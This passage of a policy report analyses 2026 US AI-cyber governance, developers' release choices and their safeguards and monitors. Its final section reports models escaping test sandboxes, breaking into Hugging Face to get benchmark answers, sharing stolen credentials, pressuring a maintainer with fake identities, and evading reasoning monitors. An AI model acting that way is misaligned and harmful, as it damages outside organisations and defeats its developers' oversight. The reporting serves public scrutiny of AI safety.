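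The order also told CISA to make security tools and services easier to get for state and local governments and for organisations that run essential services, including small banks, utilities and hospitals in rural areas. Where appropriate, this could include access to the most capable models. In principle, this offers small organisations more than the British ministers' letter did. But the order provided no new money. It told the Office of Management and Budget to check whether existing grant programmes had spare funds for applicants developing AI tools that detect flaws. A rural hospital with no security staff would still need somebody to run the tools and install the fixes.

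The order's only clause aimed at attackers directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it has no deadline.

### The clearinghouse

The Treasury had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that chose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws so that participants don't interfere with each other, to confirm that the flaws are real, to decide which to fix first, and to help distribute the patches. This work matters more when models find flaws faster than people can fix them, which was also the concern behind the NCSC's "patch wave" warning in May.

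The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordinating effort that does not direct companies to fix anything. The administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, or how it would protect sensitive data. The last omission is serious because a central list of unpatched flaws in essential software would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

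Hsiao (2026) reported in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* that analysts were already asking whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed, a harder task than finding more of them. CSIS thought the choice of the Treasury reflected the priority given to banks and Bessent's role since April, but was concerned that much of the government's cyber expertise is in agencies that the order only requires the Treasury to consult.

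Gold Eagle is a reasonable response to Anthropic's claims about finding software flaws. Like faster patching, it does much less against an intruder who is already inside a network.

### The benchmark, the threshold and the 30 days

The order's section on models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

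They also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. Some news reports describe them as a period before public release, which can come much later. Under the order, the government could have had Mythos Preview before the Project Glasswing partners did. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would comply with the text.

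The order does not specify what happens if the government is alarmed by what it finds. It gives no agency the power to delay or block a release, and it bars any reading of the section that would authorise a mandatory licence. A model that crosses the government's threshold triggers only an invitation to share it, whereas developers' own thresholds usually come with a promise to act, such as by strengthening safeguards.

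The outcome of the order's deadlines is clear for the clearinghouse and fairly clear for the framework. The rest are unconfirmed.

| Task | Lead | Due (2026) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise defence of military and national security systems | Secretary of War, Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Unconfirmed |
| Issue binding directives, widen access to security tools | CISA | 2 July | Unconfirmed |
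| Form the clearinghouse | Treasury | 2 July | Launched 14 July |
| Look for grant money for AI flaw detection | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July | Unconfirmed |
| Expand hiring of security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Unconfirmed |
| Develop the classified benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August | Unconfirmed |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August | Met, according to the White House, but unpublished |

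### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials in Washington to review the text. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described this text as the current draft and wrote that it was unclear whether the work was finished.

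Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details. The order makes the benchmark classified but does not require secrecy for the framework, so the administration chose to keep the framework secret. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know. The unknowns included which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last of these directly affects Britain, because AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it.

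The public may also have lost a source of test results. Officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

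Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small developer that has not seen the rules can't tell whether its next model will fall under them, while its largest rivals can plan around them.

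The arrangement also may not have been fully voluntary. Forlini reports that in June the government put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models became available again. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Companies that saw a rival's products taken off the market for a time may not feel free to decline a government invitation to take part. Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

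### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, the White House announced a second executive order and an industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and has no bearing on security.

The accord has more in it. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

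- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

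The accord creates no legal requirement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The article also notes that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to. The accord leaves room for later laws.

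The external auditor is the most useful addition, since the June order does not provide for a check by anyone outside government and the developer. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the published descriptions include no duty to tell the public. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He did not say who might sit on it.

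### Whether voluntary review is enough

CSIS doubted that the June order would change how developers deal with the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models for national security risks before release. On this view, the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies, which is a small response to a model that the Treasury Secretary had warned banks about within a day.

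Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, backed the order but said he "would go farther", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would make reporting and monitoring mandatory through an evaluation programme at the Energy Department. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to the framework, writing that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

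The administration argues that mandatory rules for AI developers would do more harm than good. The order's opening lines attribute American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden developers with regulation. In a post that Newsday quotes, the White House said that developers would voluntarily share "cutting-edge cyber models" to help secure critical infrastructure, and that overseeing all new models would be government overreach. Trump himself emphasised staying ahead of China.

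CSIS answered that Americans overwhelmingly want the federal government to regulate AI, and that public distrust could itself hold the industry back. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. CSIS makes a fair political point, but public support for a measure is weak evidence that it would stop an attack.

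The administration has a better argument on timing, at least for a short review. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models by four to seven months in mid-2026, which is roughly how long defenders can use a better model before attackers have a comparable one. If the developer would otherwise have released the model to trusted partners immediately, a 90-day government review could use up between two fifths and three quarters of that time. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter.

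But this is an argument for 30 days over 90, and a compulsory review could be just as short. The choice between voluntary and compulsory review depends on who would refuse. The largest American developers were already cooperating, so compelling them might gain little. A developer about to release an open-weight model is a harder case, because a review after release would come too late. According to Axios, officials and companies discussed open-source models at the August meeting, but its sources did not elaborate. Chinese developers are outside the framework, and an American licensing law probably could not reach them either.

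The order's larger weakness is that it sets no consequences for a bad result. If Congress only made access compulsory, the NSA would learn more about dangerous models, but the order would still give it no power to hold one back. The NSA would have to ask the developer to do so, or the government would have to use another power, as it did with export controls in June.

### Judging a threshold that nobody can see

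An outsider can't judge whether the order is proportionate without knowing its threshold. If the NSA designated any model that can finish a range like The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would both have qualified in the spring, and strong open-weight models might be only months from qualifying. If a model instead had to defeat a well-defended network monitored by people, AISI's spring tests could not show that any model would have qualified. The same order would cover several companies' leading models under the first threshold and perhaps none under the second.

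The test conditions matter as much as the pass mark. Nobody outside the process knows whether the benchmark uses puzzles or cyber ranges, how many tokens a model gets, or whether testers switch off its safeguards.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the government treats similar models alike. The UK Treasury lost the Bank Mellat case because it had not treated similar cases alike. American courts do not apply the European test, but the same concern applies here. If the NSA designated one company's model and left out a rival that scored about as well, the rival's customers and the public could not know.

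There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. They may contain unpatched flaws, and a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them on purpose. These reasons apply much less to the rules for choosing trusted partners or the terms on which companies hand over a model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two fixes for the order. The NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent body can catch its mistakes. The first fix would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The order also lacks criteria for trusted partners, so the second would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish them.

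Outside assessors would make errors less likely but would cause some delay. Their work would still be secret, so the public would have to trust them instead of the NSA. The government could let the public judge more for itself, without revealing any test tasks, by publishing how many models it has designated and whether its benchmark includes active defenders.

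## Developers restricting access to their most capable models

The June order gives the US government an early look at new models but no power to block their release. Developers still largely decide whether to release their models, and in 2026 three developers of models with strong hacking abilities made different choices. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with tighter safeguards for the public and looser ones for customers it had vetted. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and then published the model's weights (its parameters).

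### How a test result becomes a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A "hardened" target is one whose owner has strengthened it against attack.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI committed to |
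|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for this level |

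OpenAI made the commitment to halt because it had not yet worked out what would make a Critical model safe. It had no such model in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

Mythos Preview would probably have counted as at least High under these definitions, because Anthropic's claims about exploiting operating systems and browsers fit the second part of the High definition. AISI's range was weakly defended, so it was not a hardened target.

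Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset score that signals the model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then test the model in more depth. The testers use a version that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals, and they give it the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

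OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. Outsiders may test the model or offer opinions only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it.

OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It might argue that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, or that monitoring catches misuse in time. It can also argue that the people with access are trustworthy, which is the reasoning behind Daybreak, its programme for vetted customers.

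Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI wrote that its own pairing of a capabilities report with a safeguards report parallels Anthropic's policy.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

A threshold sets minimum conditions for release, so a developer that withholds a model can't fall short of them. Anthropic's choice in April was the most cautious of the three, but that caution matters less than whether the choice gave defenders enough time to fix anything.

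The best evidence that Project Glasswing improved security is Mozilla's repair of the 271 flaws that the restricted model found in Firefox. Firefox users didn't need access to the model to benefit, only to install the update. The project is most useful for this kind of software, where one supplier can fix a flaw for millions of people at once.

The programme does less to address weaknesses in how an organisation has set up its own network. A bank outside the programme could wait for its suppliers' patches but, unlike JPMorgan Chase, couldn't use the model to search its own software and systems.

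Anthropic's lead over other developers was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within weeks. Anthropic also may not have decided alone how long to delay, since Kevin Hassett said in April that the company had agreed to wait for officials.

### OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" and releases it

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical. OpenAI had concluded this only the night before. It delayed the release to add safeguards. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023.

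OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September. It confirmed the Critical rating, OpenAI's first for any model, and declared the safeguards good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The rating is based on benchmarks and on attacks that experts supervised. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

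The experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These tests cover the initial break-in, which AISI's ranges leave out.

OpenAI seems to have applied its definition cautiously. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the published examples cover only a few. A company that wanted to avoid the higher classification could have cited the word "many" to keep the model at High and release it sooner.

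The safeguards are harder to judge. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In production, separate classifiers also screen requests, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. The share of requests that get through should therefore be lower than the 8.5% in the test, although an attacker who is refused can try again.

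OpenAI also added monitoring to guard against the model attacking something that no user had asked it to attack. The monitoring reads the model's written reasoning and actions and can stop a task. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the monitoring that OpenAI announced in August added about 20% in computing overhead.

Monitoring may also be becoming less effective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade detection, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break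 security rules.

### Whether the release kept to OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's general rule requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI judged that it met this rule. Its actions were less consistent with two narrower commitments.

OpenAI had committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. In August it delayed parts of Astra's development, but after a two-week pause in some training it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run, four days before it announced the Critical rating. This was a fairly serious slowdown, but not a halt. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, although its framework also calls for extra safeguards on models forecast to reach Critical.

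OpenAI published requirements for the safeguards. They must "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These requirements could count as the missing standard, although they include no threshold for passing and OpenAI published them together with its verdict that Astra had passed.

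OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework 11 days after it first said that Astra might be at that level, and on 1 September it judged the model by the 2025 definition.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 17 November and quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the accompanying model GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. It also disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened during its testing, and that it had responded by adjusting what both models refuse. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at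 evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

Both GPT-6.2 models therefore had weaker protection in at least one layer before OpenAI intervened. This matters when interpreting AISI's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI ran with the safeguards off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Ordinary users can access the model in that state only if the safeguards fail.

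### Daybreak and its vetted customers

Safeguards that stop attackers also stop defenders, because both ask a model to find flaws and show that they are exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak, as it set out on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved customers the general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI trained specially for security work.

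The difference between Blue and Red is large. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to these requests. It helps with more ordinary work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents. A company that wants to test its own systems by attacking them needs Red.

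To use OpenAI's models with reduced safeguards, customers must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring, stay within approved uses and make legal declarations. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password. These checks should deter casual misuse but would do less to stop a dishonest employee at an approved firm. OpenAI accepts that reducing safeguards carries extra risk.

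On 5 November OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a stronger specialised model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that a select group of Daybreak Red customers got it first, with the rest to follow. In OpenAI's tests, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This staged release looks much like Project Glasswing, although OpenAI was also selling a public model of the same generation at the time.

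GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, months after Mozilla had fixed the 271 that Mythos Preview had found. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the result suggests that one round of searching and fixing doesn't remove all of a program's serious flaws, and that each stronger model leads to another round.

Flaws also take longer to fix than to find. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder extra privileges. The model had also found at least five flaws in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database. Google had already fixed one of the V8 flaws that the model found, but OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and fix the remaining flaws.

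### Moonshot filters the training data and publishes the weights

Developers cannot vet or monitor users once anyone can download a model, so Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data instead. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. By 3 December, the model led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

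The filtering doubled the share of the test that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept more than four fifths of the improvement it would have had without the filtering. A lot of a model's skill at attacking computers comes from ordinary programming and the ability to work through long problems, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

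Filtering has an advantage over refusals. Anyone with the weights can train a refusal away, but they would have to teach the model a skill it never learned, which someone with suitable data might manage. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests that developers who plan to publish weights test the model after the kind of further training an attacker might do. If Moonshot measured the 81% on the model as it shipped, the figure is a lower bound on what the model could reach after such training.

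A drop of 9.5 points also can't justify a release by itself, because 81% is low only in comparison with 90.5%. To justify a release, Moonshot would need to set a threshold beforehand, above which it would keep the weights private, and the model would have to score below it. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Moonshot can't tighten access after releasing the weights if it turns out to have misjudged a model.

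### How long the head start lasts

The case for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to make repairs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. OpenAI also wrote that the window was narrowing.

The length of the window depends on who is catching up. OpenAI's fast progress matters less than it seems, because a rival with a closed model can also restrict access. AISI estimated the window for open-weight models at four to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but its score comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that the model had caught up.

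Four to seven months is enough time for a browser maker to fix several hundred flaws and send out the fixes, and probably enough for a well-run company to install them. Hospitals and water companies that are slow to replace old systems may still be exposed when the open-weight models arrive.

OpenAI's own schedule was tighter, with only 24 days between giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August and releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra to the public. After that, the defenders' advantage depended on Astra's refusals, because nothing else kept the public from using all of the model's skills.

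### Who gets protected, and who decides

The main objection to restricted access is that private companies choose who gets protected. Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners, and OpenAI decides who enters Daybreak. Both have commercial reasons to favour large customers, who can also complete the paperwork more easily. The US order would give the government a say, but without published criteria outsiders can't check how it chooses either.

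The objection that restricting access to a model hurts defenders is strongest for organisations with their own software or unusual networks. They get little from other people's patches, so they need the model itself or someone to run it for them. The objection is weaker for widely used software, where giving access to the maintainers may be enough. A patch for Firefox, for example, protects everyone who installs it, whoever found the flaw.

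The safeguards also inconvenience the public. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to disrupt users more at launch than it ultimately wanted. They could pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Competition could also weaken the restrictions, because one developer's careless release can lead another to loosen its safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, must announce the change, and must stay more protective than the rival.

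Under the legal test of proportionality, OpenAI's approach is the less drastic alternative to Anthropic's, because legitimate users get the model and OpenAI tries to block only the dangerous uses. If the safeguards work, it would be hard to argue that withholding the model entirely is necessary. OpenAI's figures don't settle whether they work, since they come from its own tests, and the regression in GPT-6.2 suggests that a developer has to show that its safeguards work again for each model. Until outsiders have tried hard to break the safeguards on a particular Critical model, a short period of restricted access seems better, provided that the maintainers of widely used software are among the first to get access.

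## AI models that entered real systems during tests, and the official response

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. AISI disclosed similar behaviour in its testing. The testers had meant the models to attack simulated targets and, as is usual in such tests, had switched off some of the models' safeguards.

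### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models are told to find and exploit software flaws. The research model carried out most of the break-in.

The test environment had no direct internet access. Models could install software only through an internal service, but they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke into its systems to get them.

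OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The models used credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

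This was an autonomous attack on a real company, so it provides evidence about defended networks, which AISI's April test could not. OpenAI concluded that AI agents (models that act through software tools) can "successfully attack hardened production environments", but the evidence is more mixed. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, though only after the models had reached the test answers.

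Agents in separate test runs also left notes for each other on the internal service, sharing stolen credentials and working techniques. A single attempt at a cyber range doesn't allow this, so a score for one model working alone may understate what many copies can do together.

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent this. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service, and took the service offline. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way out on 8 July.

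### Four developers and one testing company

Most of the other incidents had a simpler cause. The models were supposed to be offline during capture-the-flag tests, but some test environments had a live internet connection. Irregular, the outside evaluator that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, was running the tests for all four developers. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

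The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The company found a fourth in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

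In all four cases, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on, in some runs because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
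- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
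- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task.

By 30 July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because the site had the same name as the fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

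Meta followed on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a flaw in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly left the model with internet access. The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal environment. In NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), Huo called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

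Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in public code repositories in the other two. Here too, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Irregular said it had told the affected developers in late July. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google in its headline of keeping the matter quiet "for months", though the delay was about seven weeks if Google first learned of the break-ins from Irregular.

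### AISI's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, though it wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

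Some prompts had misled the model into treating the task as unsolvable within the exercise. This doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because it also went outside the exercise in some runs where it had what it needed. AISI also admitted that it had considered open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It repeated its April advice to the public to get the security basics right and require suppliers to have Cyber Essentials certification.

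### Mistake or misalignment

Closing the internet connection would fix these errors if they were purely a matter of configuration. But if the models were also misaligned, meaning prone to act in ways their developers did not want, the problem could recur wherever a barrier fails.

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned and that no damage was done. Google said Gemini had treated the websites as part of the test and had stopped when it detected that they were not.

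Anthropic said much the same in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 9 September it revised that view and reported two kinds of misalignment, which it called biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness. It also wrote that it should have relied less on the models' stated beliefs.

The new judgement rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it generally attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. The researchers also restarted the internal research model that had stopped on its own, and it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

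That last result weakens Google's argument. A model that stops in three runs may not stop in the next thirty, so Google would need similar reruns to show that Gemini stops reliably.

In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about applying these figures to the real world because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate all four incidents.

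OpenAI described its models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the benchmark, but it also discussed the incident as an alignment problem. It had trained the research model to be persistent and wrote that persistence can amplify misalignment. Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's error and said it was investigating.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI shut down the research model and related models in late July. On 18 August it announced a broader slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports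 that much other work stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure environments.

OpenAI also set time limits for dealing with alarms. Its monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

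The rule failed on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand. Detection had improved a great deal since June, but OpenAI still couldn't reliably stop a run.

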